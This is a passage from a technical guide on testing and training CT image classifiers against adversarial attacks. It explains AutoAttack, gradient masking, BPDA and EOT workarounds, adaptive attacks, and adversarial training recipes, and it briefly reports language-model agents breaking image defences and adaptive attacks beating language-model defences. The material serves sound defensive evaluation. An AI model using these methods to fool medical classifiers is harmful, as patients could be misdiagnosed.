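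- Targeted APGD-DLR runs the same search with a different loss, aiming in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that carries the image into a wrong class, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and keeps those that help, with up to 5,000 queries to the model.

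The second loss is there because cross-entropy can fail when a network is very confident. As the probability of the correct class approaches 1, the computer may round the gradient to zero. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes none of its diagnoses, but it can leave PGD with nothing to follow. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) cancels any such multiplication. In its basic, untargeted form it is

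DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠y zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. One defence with 93.5% clean accuracy still had 89.5% accuracy under APGD-CE, but 0% under targeted APGD-DLR.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random parts. All but one had lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network lost only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%.

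AutoAttack needs changes before it can test many CT classifiers. Its DLR loss uses the third-highest class score, so it needs at least three classes, and the targeted version also uses the fourth-highest, so it needs at least four. With two classes, there is only one wrong class to target, so a developer can use the difference between the two scores as the loss. A paper that reports AutoAttack results on a benign-or-malignant classifier should describe these changes.

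Researchers still treat AutoAttack as the standard test. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) describes it as designed for reliable evaluation, and *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) presents a version of one component that needs less computation and is almost as effective as the targeted version. But AutoAttack is not the strongest attack available. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites the Margin Decomposition attack, which beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. Croce and Hein, who created AutoAttack, called it a minimal test. A model's accuracy under AutoAttack is an upper limit on its true robust accuracy.

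### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients don't lead attacks to adversarial examples that still exist near the input. Ordinary CT preprocessing can cause it by accident. For example, if the software rounds every windowed pixel to one of 256 grey levels, a very small change to a pixel usually doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. The network is no safer, because an attacker can still change pixels by whole grey levels.

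Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that seven of nine defences from one leading machine-learning conference relied on masking. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly. For operations such as rounding, they used backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker applies the real rounding when computing the network's answer, but treats it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This gradient is slightly wrong, but following it over many steps still leads to adversarial examples.

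Masking often shows up as results in the wrong order:

- FGSM fools the model more often than PGD. PGD has many chances to improve on a single step, so it has probably got stuck.
- A transfer attack fools the model more often than a white-box attack. The white-box attacker has all the information that the transfer attacker has, and more.
- Accuracy stays high at huge budgets, or hardly falls as the budget grows.
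- Random changes within the budget fool the model on images where PGD failed.
- AutoAttack leaves higher accuracy than PGD. This can also mean that someone ran the wrong version of AutoAttack or gave it pixels on the wrong scale. A tiny gap is harmless. The one model on which Croce and Hein didn't lower the reported figure differed by 0.03 points, and its developers had used PGD with 180 restarts.

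Croce and Hein tested one defence with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced its accuracy to 20.4%, while the two APGD attacks reduced it to 40.0% and 32.3%, and FAB didn't fool it on any extra images.

The oscillator network shows one of these signs too. Habibi and colleagues report 76.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but only 70.6% on adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50. They find it reassuring that accuracy fell steadily as PGD took more steps and that it was higher under Square Attack (81.8%) than under the gradient attacks. They also acknowledge that stronger adaptive attacks might lower the figure. Given the transfer result, the network's robust accuracy at that budget is at most 70.6%.

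### Defences that use randomness

Some defences add random noise to the image, resize it at random or switch off random parts of the network, so each run gives a different gradient. An attacker who uses a single gradient fits the perturbation to one random draw, and the attack may fail on the next.

Athalye and colleagues dealt with this by averaging the gradient over many draws at every step, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT):

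gradient ≈ (1/K) Σₖ ∇ₓL(θ, tₖ(x), y)

Each tₖ is one random version of the defence's processing, and K is the number of draws. Suppose one pixel's true slope is +0.1, but single measurements vary randomly around it with a standard deviation of 1. One draw gives the correct sign 54% of the time. Averaging 20 draws raises this to 67%, and averaging 100 raises it to 84%. PGD needs only a modest advantage over chance at each pixel because the image has tens of thousands of pixels.

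The randomised version of AutoAttack uses 20 draws per step. Croce and Hein ran it on nine randomised models and got lower accuracy than reported on all nine, by more than ten points on seven. One model's accuracy fell from 52.8% to 26.3%. A developer should keep raising the number of draws until accuracy stops falling, because 20 may not be enough for a very noisy defence. Carlini and colleagues also suggest fixing the randomness at a single draw and attacking the resulting model. If that fails, the attack isn't working, and the result doesn't show whether randomness helps.

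### Adaptive attacks

AutoAttack isn't tailored to particular defences, so the last attack should be designed for the defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), demonstrated the process on thirteen defences. They read each paper for reasons the defence might fail, wrote a loss that gradient descent could use against it, ran the attack, and used what they learned to improve the loss. They argued that the original tests had been too weak to show whether the techniques worked, but didn't conclude that all the techniques were worthless.

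For a CT classifier with an attention module, a developer could start by checking the function that produces the attention weights. Many modules use a sigmoid, which turns any number into a weight g between 0 and 1. Its slope is g(1 − g), which is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when it is 0.999. Weights close to 0 or 1 can therefore hide part of the gradient. The attacker can substitute a gentler curve when computing the gradient, as in BPDA. They can also add a loss term that moves attention away from the nodule, or compute adversarial examples on the matched model without the module and transfer them. If a new attack of this kind fails, the developer should try it on an undefended model to check that it can succeed at all.

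AI agents can now do some of this work. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents the code of 51 published image defences and 24 simplified versions written as exercises. A defence counted as broken if an agent cut its accuracy to less than half of its accuracy on clean images. In the paper's final version, the agents together broke 37% of the published defences and 87% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4, the best single model named, broke 30% of the published defences.

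Most failures in the first version of the benchmark came from messy software. The best agent at that stage got only 31 of the 51 defences to classify an image properly, obtained gradients from 22 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written in an outdated version of TensorFlow, a programming library. An agent's failure is therefore poor evidence that a defence is strong. But the attempts cost only about $0.50 to $4 per defence, so any developer can afford one. These agents used models from 2024 and 2025. Current models are much better at programming and would probably break more defences.

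Adaptive attacks have also overturned results outside imaging. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) tested twelve defences for language models with adaptive attacks, which succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. In the original evaluations, almost no attacks had succeeded against most of these defences.

### Attack transfer between medical models

A transfer test can reveal masking, and it also simulates an attacker who doesn't have the hospital's model. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent medical comparison. It covers microscope images of tissue, skin images, retinal images and chest X-rays, but no CT. The study used four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. Curl and colleagues computed seven kinds of attack on each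 model, at five L∞ budgets from 2/255 to 32/255, and tried the altered images on every model of the same type. That gave 3,500 combinations.

Transferred attacks succeeded 72% to 82% of the time between convolutional networks, depending on the pair, and 91% to 93% of the time between transformers. ResNet-50 was the hardest convolutional network to fool and Inception-v3 the easiest. An attack that combined gradients from several models succeeded 92% of the time on average, compared with about 81% for each of the other attacks.

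These figures are much weaker evidence than they look, because Curl and colleagues used networks trained on ordinary photographs and didn't train them further on the medical images. They also counted every misclassified image as a successful attack, including any that the network would have got wrong anyway. Counted this way, a network that guesses at random among the nine tissue types would show an 89% attack success rate.

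The small effect of the perturbation budget supports this explanation. Increasing ε sixteenfold raised transfer success between convolutional networks only from 75.5% to 79.0%. A simple reading is that many of the images were already misclassified, though Curl and colleagues conclude instead that success is largely independent of the size of the change. Another problem is that the combined attack apparently used gradients from every model of a type, including the target, which would make it partly a white-box attack.

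A useful CT version of this study would start with networks that classify the scans well and count only images that the target network had classified correctly before the attack. It would also test attacks created using one type of network on the other type, which this study left out.

### Sensitivity, specificity and the commonest class

Medical test sets are often unbalanced, which can make a useless model look robust. If 100 of 497 test slices show disease, a model that labels every slice "healthy" has 79.9% accuracy, and no attack can lower it because the label never changes. Failed adversarial training can produce such a model. If clean and robust accuracy both equal the share of the most common class, that is a strong hint that this has happened.

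Two other measures expose the problem. Sensitivity is the share of diseased slices that the model calls diseased, and specificity is the share of healthy slices that it calls healthy. The table compares the constant model with an invented classifier that works properly until someone attacks it:

| Model | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "healthy" | 79.9% | 0% | 100% |
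| Working classifier, no attack | 93.2% | 90.0% | 94.0% |
| Same classifier, under attack | 75.9% | 20.0% | 89.9% |

Under attack, the classifier misses four out of five diseased slices, even though its accuracy is 75.9%. An attacker who wants to hide disease cares only about sensitivity, while one who wants an unnecessary operation approved cares about specificity. The developer should calculate both measures with the threshold chosen on the validation set, since nobody in a hospital would know to adjust it during an attack. If the classifier gives a result for each patient, the paper should also report both measures per patient.

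### Small test sets

Suppose a model classifies 86% of 497 slices correctly. If the slices were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be

86% ± 1.96 × √(0.86 × 0.14 / 497) ≈ 86% ± 3 points

Slices from one patient are not independent, because anatomy that causes the network to misclassify one slice will probably cause it to misclassify the next. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of slices per patient and ρ is the correlation between results for slices from the same patient. If the 497 slices come from 50 patients and ρ is 0.5, the variance is about 5.5 times as large and the interval grows to about ±7 points. A developer can avoid guessing ρ by bootstrapping, which involves drawing patients at random with replacement, recalculating the accuracy, repeating this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results.

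With such intervals, a small gain from a new module can easily be indistinguishable from chance. Suppose that adding attention corrects 30 of the 497 slices but introduces errors on 20 others. Accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −0.8 to 4.8 points even if the slices are independent. Repeating the training with different seeds can't fix this, because every run uses the same few patients.

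### A checklist for reading a paper

Carlini and colleagues warn that their longer checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient", and the same is true of this one. A reader should usually disregard the robustness figure if the answer to any of the first five questions is no.

1. Did the researchers split the data by patient, before making altered copies?
2. Does the paper give the norm, the budget, the CT window and the pixel scale?
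3. Did the attacker have full access to the defended model, including its preprocessing?
4. Did the researchers use PGD with many steps and several restarts, and show that more steps made no difference?
5. Does the same attack defeat a matched undefended model?
6. Did they run AutoAttack, and adapt it if the classifier has only two or three classes?
7. Did they design an attack for this particular defence?
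8. If the defence uses randomness, did they average gradients over enough draws?
9. Do white-box attacks beat transfer attacks, and does accuracy collapse at very large budgets?
10. Is robust accuracy clearly higher than the share of the commonest class, and does the paper give sensitivity and specificity under attack?
11. Does the paper say how many patients are in the test set, and is the claimed gain larger than the uncertainty that this number implies?
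12. Did the researchers train each model several times, and choose the final version without looking at the test set?
13. Have they released the code and the trained model, so that someone else can attack it?

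## Adversarial training step by step

Adversarial training attacks the network as it trains and uses the resulting adversarial examples as training images. Dong and colleagues call it the most effective defence and built their benchmark of medical models around it. Researchers worked out most of its details on photographs, usually CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. These results show which settings matter but don't predict how accurate a CT classifier will be.

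### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss low. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is an attack, in practice PGD, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. If the loss were low at the true maximum for every training image, no permitted change could fool the network on any of them. PGD finds only an approximate maximum, so a low training loss does not guarantee that the network resists every permitted change, even on the training images.

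Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, from optimisation theory, allows the training procedure to find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and follow the gradient there, without accounting for this change. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither holds here. The loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

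### The training loop

```
for each epoch:
    for each batch of slices x with labels y:
        x  = augment(x)
        x' = clip(x + random values from −ε to ε, 0, 1)
        repeat K times:                        # attack the current network
            g  = gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to x'
            x' = x' + α · sign(g)
            x' = clip(x', x − ε, x + ε)        # stay within the budget
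            x' = clip(x', 0, 1)                # stay a valid image
        h = gradient of L(θ, x', y) with respect to θ
        θ = θ − η · h                          # η is the learning rate
    measure clean and PGD accuracy on the validation patients
    save θ if PGD accuracy is the best so far
```

The attack has to use the current weights, because a network trained on reused adversarial examples can learn those particular images and stay vulnerable to new ones. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. Scaled to a budget of 4/255, this becomes seven steps of 1/255. One random start per batch is enough, because each image gets a new one in the next epoch.

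### One step by hand

This example uses a classifier with only two input pixels, each with a value from −1 to 1. Its score for disease is s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and a logistic function turns the score into a probability p. Both weights are 2, the attack budget is 0.1 and the learning rate is 1. A diseased image has the pixels (0.50, 0.05), so its score is 1.1, p is 0.75 and the loss is 0.29.

Lowering either pixel lowers the score, so the attacker lowers both by 0.1 and gets (0.40, −0.05). The score falls to 0.7, p to 0.668, and the loss rises to 0.403. For this model, gradient descent adds (1 − p)xᵢ to each weight:

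w₁ = 2 + 0.332 × 0.40 = 2.133

w₂ = 2 + 0.332 × (−0.05) = 1.983

A new attack on the updated model produces a loss of 0.386, slightly lower than before. Ordinary training on the clean image would have raised both weights, to 2.125 and 2.012. The second pixel is useful on clean images, but it is so faint that the attacker can reverse its meaning. Adversarial training therefore lowers its weight, and many such steps would bring it close to zero. Mouton and colleagues found faint patterns of this kind in medical images, including CT. A model that stops relying on them usually loses some accuracy on clean images.

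### One attack step or many

FGSM needs only one gradient, which makes it a much cheaper training attack than PGD. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, showed that it can work if each attack starts from a random point. They tested their networks with 50 steps of PGD and ten restarts:

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
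| FGSM, no random start | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start, step of ε | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start, step of 1.25ε | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start, step of 2ε | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

Without a random start, FGSM changes almost every pixel by exactly ε. A random start followed by a step of 2ε does the same, because the step moves every pixel to the ε limit or past it, and clipping brings it back to the limit. The network never trains on smaller changes, which Wong and colleagues suggest is why it fails. With a step of 1.25ε, about 62% of pixels end at the limit and the rest inside it.

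Wong and colleagues named this failure catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the one-step attack it trains on, while its accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to about zero. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) reports that accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in a single epoch of FGSM training. More frequent measurements showed that the drop took only 75 batches. Clean accuracy rose at the same time, and even three-step PGD failed to reveal the collapse, with accuracy under it climbing to 86%.

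Pan also measured the training loss along a straight path between the robust weights and the collapsed ones. The loss varied by no more than 7.5%, although PGD accuracy fell by about three quarters, so minimising the loss would do little to move the weights back. Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the weights and restores it whenever PGD accuracy on the validation set drops too far. This prevented collapse in every run of a method that also penalises differences between the model's outputs on clean and attacked images, but it failed with plain FGSM training. Other remedies, which *SORA* (2026) groups by strategy, add random noise, penalise abnormal adversarial examples or adapt the step size.

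*FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared more than twenty methods using the same network, data and schedule, with three runs of each. PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and took about 7,000 seconds. The best one-step methods came within a point of that in 2,600 to 2,900 seconds. Other one-step methods were unreliable. Wong and colleagues' method averaged 43.1%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 points between runs. NuAT scored 50.1% on CIFAR-10 but only 14.4% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, where PGD with averaging scored 26.9%.

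A method that works on one set of photographs can fail on another, and CT scans are even less similar to either set. CT data sets are often small enough to make PGD training practical, so a developer should generally use it for the final model and keep one-step training for early experiments.

### Clean images and the size of the budget

Mądry and colleagues trained only on adversarial examples. The alternative, which goes back to Goodfellow and colleagues, is to include clean images as well. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Training with Data Augmentation for Medical Imaging Classification*, write the mixed loss as

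L(θ, x, y) + λ · L(θ, x′, y)

With λ = 1, clean and adversarial images count equally. In the two-pixel example, the clean image would raise w₂ by 0.012 and the adversarial one would lower it by 0.017, so the two largely cancel. Training on both kinds of image tends to protect clean accuracy because the model keeps some of the fragile patterns. Some recipes also use dual batch normalisation, which gives clean and adversarial images separate normalisation layers.

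Martínez-Martínez and colleagues' own method computes the main loss on adversarial examples only and adds a penalty when the network gives different probabilities for the clean, adversarial and augmented versions of an image. They report that it resisted attacks better than six alternatives on mammograms, X-rays and ultrasound while keeping accuracy on clean images high, but they didn't test it on CT. A developer who expects a serious attacker should start with adversarial examples alone, and add clean ones if accuracy on clean images falls too far.

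The training budget should normally be the one in the threat model. For the X-rays and ultrasound, Martínez-Martínez and colleagues instead chose the budget at which an undefended model's accuracy began to fall. This keeps training manageable, but the budget then reflects the model's weakness, not what an attacker could do. Mądry and colleagues' networks did at least as well at smaller budgets as at the training budget, so training at the largest budget of interest also covers the smaller ones.

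A large budget can stop a network from learning at all. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks with PGD, the networks assigned every image the same class, although they could learn the task from clean images. One precaution is to raise ε gradually, for example from 0 to 4/255 over the first ten epochs, with α kept at a quarter of the current ε. The validation attack should use the full budget from the first epoch, since otherwise the early checkpoints will look more robust than they are.

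### TRADES

TRADES is the best-known alternative to PGD training. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start from the fact that a classifier can fail under attack in two ways. Either it misclassifies the clean image, or it classifies the clean image correctly but the decision boundary lies within ε of it. TRADES has a separate loss term for each:

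min over θ of the average of [ L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of KL( p(x) ‖ p(x + δ) ) ]

Here p(x) is the network's list of class probabilities. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σₖ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), measures how much two such lists differ and is zero when they match. The attack searches for the image whose probabilities differ most from the clean ones, regardless of the label. The search has to start slightly away from the clean image, where the divergence has zero gradient.

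The weight β controls how strongly the loss penalizes differences between the network's predictions on clean and attacked scans. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ.) Suppose a network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean scan and 0.6 on the attacked one. The clean loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so the weighted divergence is about twice the clean loss at β = 1 and about 13 times the clean loss at β = 6. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 87.0% to 81.7% and raised PGD accuracy from 44.7% to 50.6%. A hospital that cares more about accuracy on clean scans than about resisting attacks can choose a lower β.

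However, a low β risks gradient masking, which Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) sometimes found with TRADES in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 ten times at each setting. With β = 3 and a learning rate of 0.1, masking appeared in all ten runs at a batch size of 128, in seven at 256 and in none at 512. With β = 1, it appeared in every run. One masked network scored 28.7% under ten-step PGD but 10.4% under AutoAttack.

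This matters for CT because large 3D inputs often force developers to use small batches. But Li and colleagues saw more masking with 100 classes than with ten, so a classifier with two or three classes may be less prone to it. Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 removed the problem at β = 3 and a batch size of 128.

### Robust overfitting

Part of TRADES's apparent advantage came from when training stopped. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that networks trained with PGD for too long became less robust on test images, even as they improved on the training images. On CIFAR-10, PGD accuracy peaked at 56.8% soon after the first cut in the learning rate and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet, at 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) distinguishes this gradual decline,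 called robust overfitting, from catastrophic overfitting, which is sudden.

The simplest remedy is early stopping, or keeping the checkpoint with the best PGD accuracy on validation data. With early stopping, Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% using plain PGD training, matching the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. They chose the checkpoint for that result using the test set, which inflates the figure a little. They also tried weight penalties, several kinds of augmentation and smoother learning-rate schedules, but none of these alone did better than early stopping.

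Weight averaging is nearly free. After each update, the developer moves a second copy of the weights slightly towards the current ones:

θ_avg = 0.9995 · θ_avg + 0.0005 · θ

In Pan and Yao's comparison, keeping an exponential moving average of the model's weights raised the AutoAttack accuracy of PGD training from 44.3% to 50.5% and added about 1% to the training time. A decay of 0.9995 averages over roughly the last 2,000 updates, which is about five epochs of CIFAR-10. With 5,000 CT slices in batches of 32, 2,000 updates would be 13 epochs, so a decay of about 0.9988 would be closer to a five-epoch average.

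Adversarial weight perturbation attacks the weights as well as the images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) introduced it after finding that networks with a smaller gap between training and test robustness also had a flatter loss around their weights. The gap can be huge: one network reached 84% PGD accuracy on its training images and 43% on test images. The method adds a second maximisation, over a change v to the weights:

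min over θ of max over v of [ adversarial loss at θ + v ], with ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ‖θₗ‖ in each layer l

In each batch, training first computes the adversarial examples. It then adds a small perturbation v to the weights in the direction that most increases the loss on the whole batch, computes the training gradient at that point, applies the update and subtracts v. If γ is 0.005, each layer's weights may move by up to 0.5% of their overall size. *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) attributes most of the benefit to reduced robust overfitting and reports that large perturbations lower robustness. The method is most promising for small CT sets, where overfitting is likely, provided that the developer tunes γ on the validation patients.

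### Pretraining and extra data

More data also reduces robust overfitting. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reports that robustness on CIFAR-10 peaked before epoch 90 of 400 without generated images, and that adding 20 million images generated by a diffusion model moved the peak to the end of training.

Extra scans don't need expert labels. The second term of TRADES uses no label, and an ordinary classifier can supply provisional labels for the first. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) uses this version. Hospital archives hold many scans that are unlabelled for the task. Generated CT slices are riskier because the generator might blur out small lesions or reproduce the patients it learned from. The developer must therefore train the generator without the test patients and have a radiologist check samples.

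A developer can also start from a network that is already robust. In *EasyRobust*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) released several networks that they had adversarially trained on ImageNet. The best scored 75.1% on clean photographs and 47.4% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Fine-tuning on CT should also use adversarial training, since ordinary fine-tuning may bring back the fragile patterns.

### Which recipes lead in 2025 and 2026

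The highest scores come from very large networks, often trained with enormous amounts of synthetic data. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed 186 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust CIFAR-10 model had 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. Pan and Yao warn that training on hundreds of millions of generated images can blur the distinction between training and test data and make robustness look better than it is.

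Bunzel also calculated that the robust models' clean accuracy was, on average, 7.6 percentage points lower than that of similar undefended networks on CIFAR-10, and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet at 4/255.

Comparisons without extra data are more relevant to a developer with one modest data set, and those results have improved much less. PGD training with averaged weights, whose main components date from before 2021, still scores 50.5% on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network. Pan's one-step method with resets reached 50.45% and did slightly better than PGD on CIFAR-100 (27.2% against 26.9%), with about half the computation. PGD with weight averaging and early stopping is therefore a sensible method to try first for CT, and TRADES and weight perturbation are worth trying next.

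### Rare classes

Dong and colleagues note that medical data sets are often small and unbalanced, which makes overfitting worse. Adversarial training adds another risk, because a network under strong attack can lower its loss by always predicting the most common class.

The developer can draw equal numbers of diseased and healthy slices for each batch, or multiply each slice's loss by a class weight. If 20% of slices show disease, weights of 2.5 for diseased slices and 0.625 for healthy ones give both classes the same total influence. These weights change the model's update but not an L∞ attack, which uses only the sign of the gradient. The developer should choose the checkpoint by the average of sensitivity and specificity under PGD, not by plain accuracy.

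### Choices specific to CT

For narrow windows, the developer should perturb the HU values and run windowing and resizing inside the attack loop. An attack on the slice after windowing can make changes that no altered file could produce, and the network would be trained to resist them. In a brain window, these changes can cover most of a head slice, because most of the slice is bone or air. The difference is smaller for a lung window.

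If the disease is visible in single slices, 2D training is the better starting point. A volume of 128 × 128 × 64 voxels has 21 times as many values as a 224 × 224 slice, and the attack has to process all of them at every step. Batches also have to shrink to fit in memory. In both training and testing, if the three input channels are copies of one slice, they must share a single perturbation. If they are neighbouring slices, each may have its own.

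**Clipping** must keep attacked HU values within the stored range, usually −1,024 to 3,071, and attacked windowed values between 0 and 1. A common mistake is to apply the limits of 0 and 1 after standardising with ImageNet's statistics, when the valid range for the first channel is about −2.1 to 2.2. This turns every pixel darker than the ImageNet mean into the same grey, and the network then trains on damaged scans.

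**Augmentation.** Small shifts and rotations are usually safe. Cutout is unsafe because it blanks a random square of the image. A 10 mm nodule may be only six pixels wide, so a 16 × 16 square can remove it and leave the label wrong. Random crops can also remove a nodule. Brightness changes are risky too, because adding 25 HU can make normal grey matter as bright as clotted blood. Left–right flips suit lung nodule classifiers but not classifiers that identify organs. Augmentation should come before the attack, so that PGD perturbs the augmented image used in training.

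### What it costs

Ordinary training makes one forward and one backward pass per batch. PGD training makes K of each for the attack and one more for the update, or K + 1 in total. Wong and colleagues' timings fit this well. An epoch took 13 seconds with one pass per batch, 25 seconds with FGSM and 105 seconds with seven-step PGD, a ratio of about 1 : 2 : 8. (The single-pass figure comes from "free" adversarial training, which uses each backward pass to update both the image and the weights.)

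Ten attack steps lengthen a two-hour training run to 22 hours. Testing an attention module with four models and five runs of each would take 20 hours of ordinary training and 220 hours of adversarial training, a total of ten days on one graphics processor. Weight perturbation adds roughly one more pass to each training step.

### What failures look like in the training curves

The developer should plot clean accuracy and PGD accuracy for both the training and the validation patients after every epoch. Most failures leave a recognisable pattern:

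| Failure | What the curves show | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| The network always gives one class | Clean and PGD accuracy both stay at the share of the commonest class | Raise ε gradually, balance the classes, use a larger or pretrained network |
| Catastrophic overfitting | PGD accuracy drops to almost zero within an epoch or so, while clean and FGSM accuracy rise | Return to an earlier checkpoint and use more attack steps |
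| Robust overfitting | PGD accuracy keeps rising on training patients but slowly falls on validation patients, often after a cut in the learning rate | Keep the best checkpoint, average or perturb the weights, add data |
| Gradient masking under TRADES | Training accuracy on attacked images suddenly approaches or passes clean accuracy | Raise β, enlarge the batch or lower the learning rate |
| A faulty attack | Accuracy on attacked images stays close to clean accuracy from the first epoch | Run the attack on an undefended network, then check the pixel scale, step size and clipping |

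The validation attack needs at least ten PGD steps, because Pan's three-step attack missed a complete collapse. PGD alone can also miss gradient masking. In Li and colleagues' unstable runs, PGD accuracy on the validation set barely changed while the gradient-free Square Attack fooled the network far more often. Running Square Attack on a few hundred validation slices every few epochs would reveal the problem before days of training are wasted.

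## What adversarial training has gained and cost on CT scans

Adversarial training has generally made models more resistant to attacks on CT images of lung nodules, abdominal organs and plastic test objects, but how much more is less certain. Only one of the studies described here used AutoAttack, and its images measured 32 × 32 pixels. Most of the others used attacks too weak to show how well a defended classifier would resist a determined attacker. Some studies found no loss of accuracy on clean scans, but the most thoroughly tested models did lose some.

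### Lung nodules

In *Using Adversarial Images to Assess the Stability of Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Umrao and colleagues (2021) trained separate classifiers to recognise cancer on CT, mammograms and MRI. For CT, they used 2,600 lung nodules from LIDC-IDRI, a public collection of 1,018 chest scans from 15 American sites. They fine-tuned VGG16, a 16-layer network first trained on photographs, and it classified 75.4% of clean test images correctly. PGD attacks cut accuracy to 26.9% at ε = 0.002 and 25.6% at ε = 0.004.

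They then trained the network on batches in which half the images were unaltered and half came from a PGD attack. Accuracy at ε = 0.002 rose from 26.9% to 67.7%, a gain of 40.8 points. The paper gives the gain as 42.9 points, but that is probably the largest gain at any budget. The benefit shrank as the test attack grew stronger. Training with too large a budget stopped the network from learning, so it did badly on both clean and attacked images.

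The accuracies before training look odd, because PGD normally brings an undefended classifier close to zero. A comparison with the clean error rates suggests why it didn't:

| Scan | Clean accuracy | Clean error rate | Accuracy under PGD, ε = 0.004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CT | 75.4% | 24.6% | 25.6% |
| Mammogram | 76.4% | 23.6% | 23.9% |
| MRI | 93.6% | 6.4% | 6.4% |

Accuracy under attack almost equals the model's error rate on clean images. This would happen if the attack pushed each image away from the class the model had predicted rather than from the correct class. With only two classes, such an attack makes right answers wrong and wrong answers right. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, the library Joel and colleagues used, works this way when the user supplies no labels.

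If that is the explanation, the undefended CT classifier had almost no resistance to the attack at ε = 0.004, and the 25.6% consists mostly of mistakes that the attack corrected. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, quotes all three figures as evidence of fragility. The MRI classifier may have the lowest figure, and so look by far the most fragile, only because it made the fewest mistakes before the attack. The 67.7% after training may also include some corrected mistakes. A better measure would count only images that the classifier gets right both before and after the attack.

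The attack budget was also tiny. Joel and colleagues scaled the pixels to a variance of 1, so ε = 0.002 is two thousandths of a standard deviation. If the nodule images had a standard deviation of 300 HU, the attack could change each pixel by only 0.6 HU, compared with 23.5 HU for a budget of 4/255 in the lung window. A file that stores whole HU values can't record a change of 0.6 HU. Joel and colleagues also split the data 2:1 into training and test sets but don't say whether they kept all of a patient's nodules in the same set.

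In *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Understanding Systems*, Paul, Schabath and colleagues (2020) used nodules from the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), a large American study of CT screening. Three networks predicted malignancy correctly in 75% to 76% of cases. FGSM lowered their accuracy to 46.4%, 39.2% and 39.7%, while an attack that altered a single pixel lowered it only to 72% to 73%.

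As a defence, Paul and colleagues added adversarial images to the training set and combined several networks, each trained from different random starting weights, into an ensemble. The ensemble scored 82.3% under FGSM and 81.4% under the one-pixel attack, both higher than any of the three original networks scored on clean images. The ensemble may have been a better classifier, or the attack may have been ineffective against it, for example because the attack used gradients from the original networks.

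The result doesn't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the ensemble, and FGSM is too weak an attack to show how robust either one is. The test set was also small. Almost all the percentages are consistent with 237 cases, for which the 95% interval around 82.3% would be about ±5 points.

### A COVID-19 defence without a result

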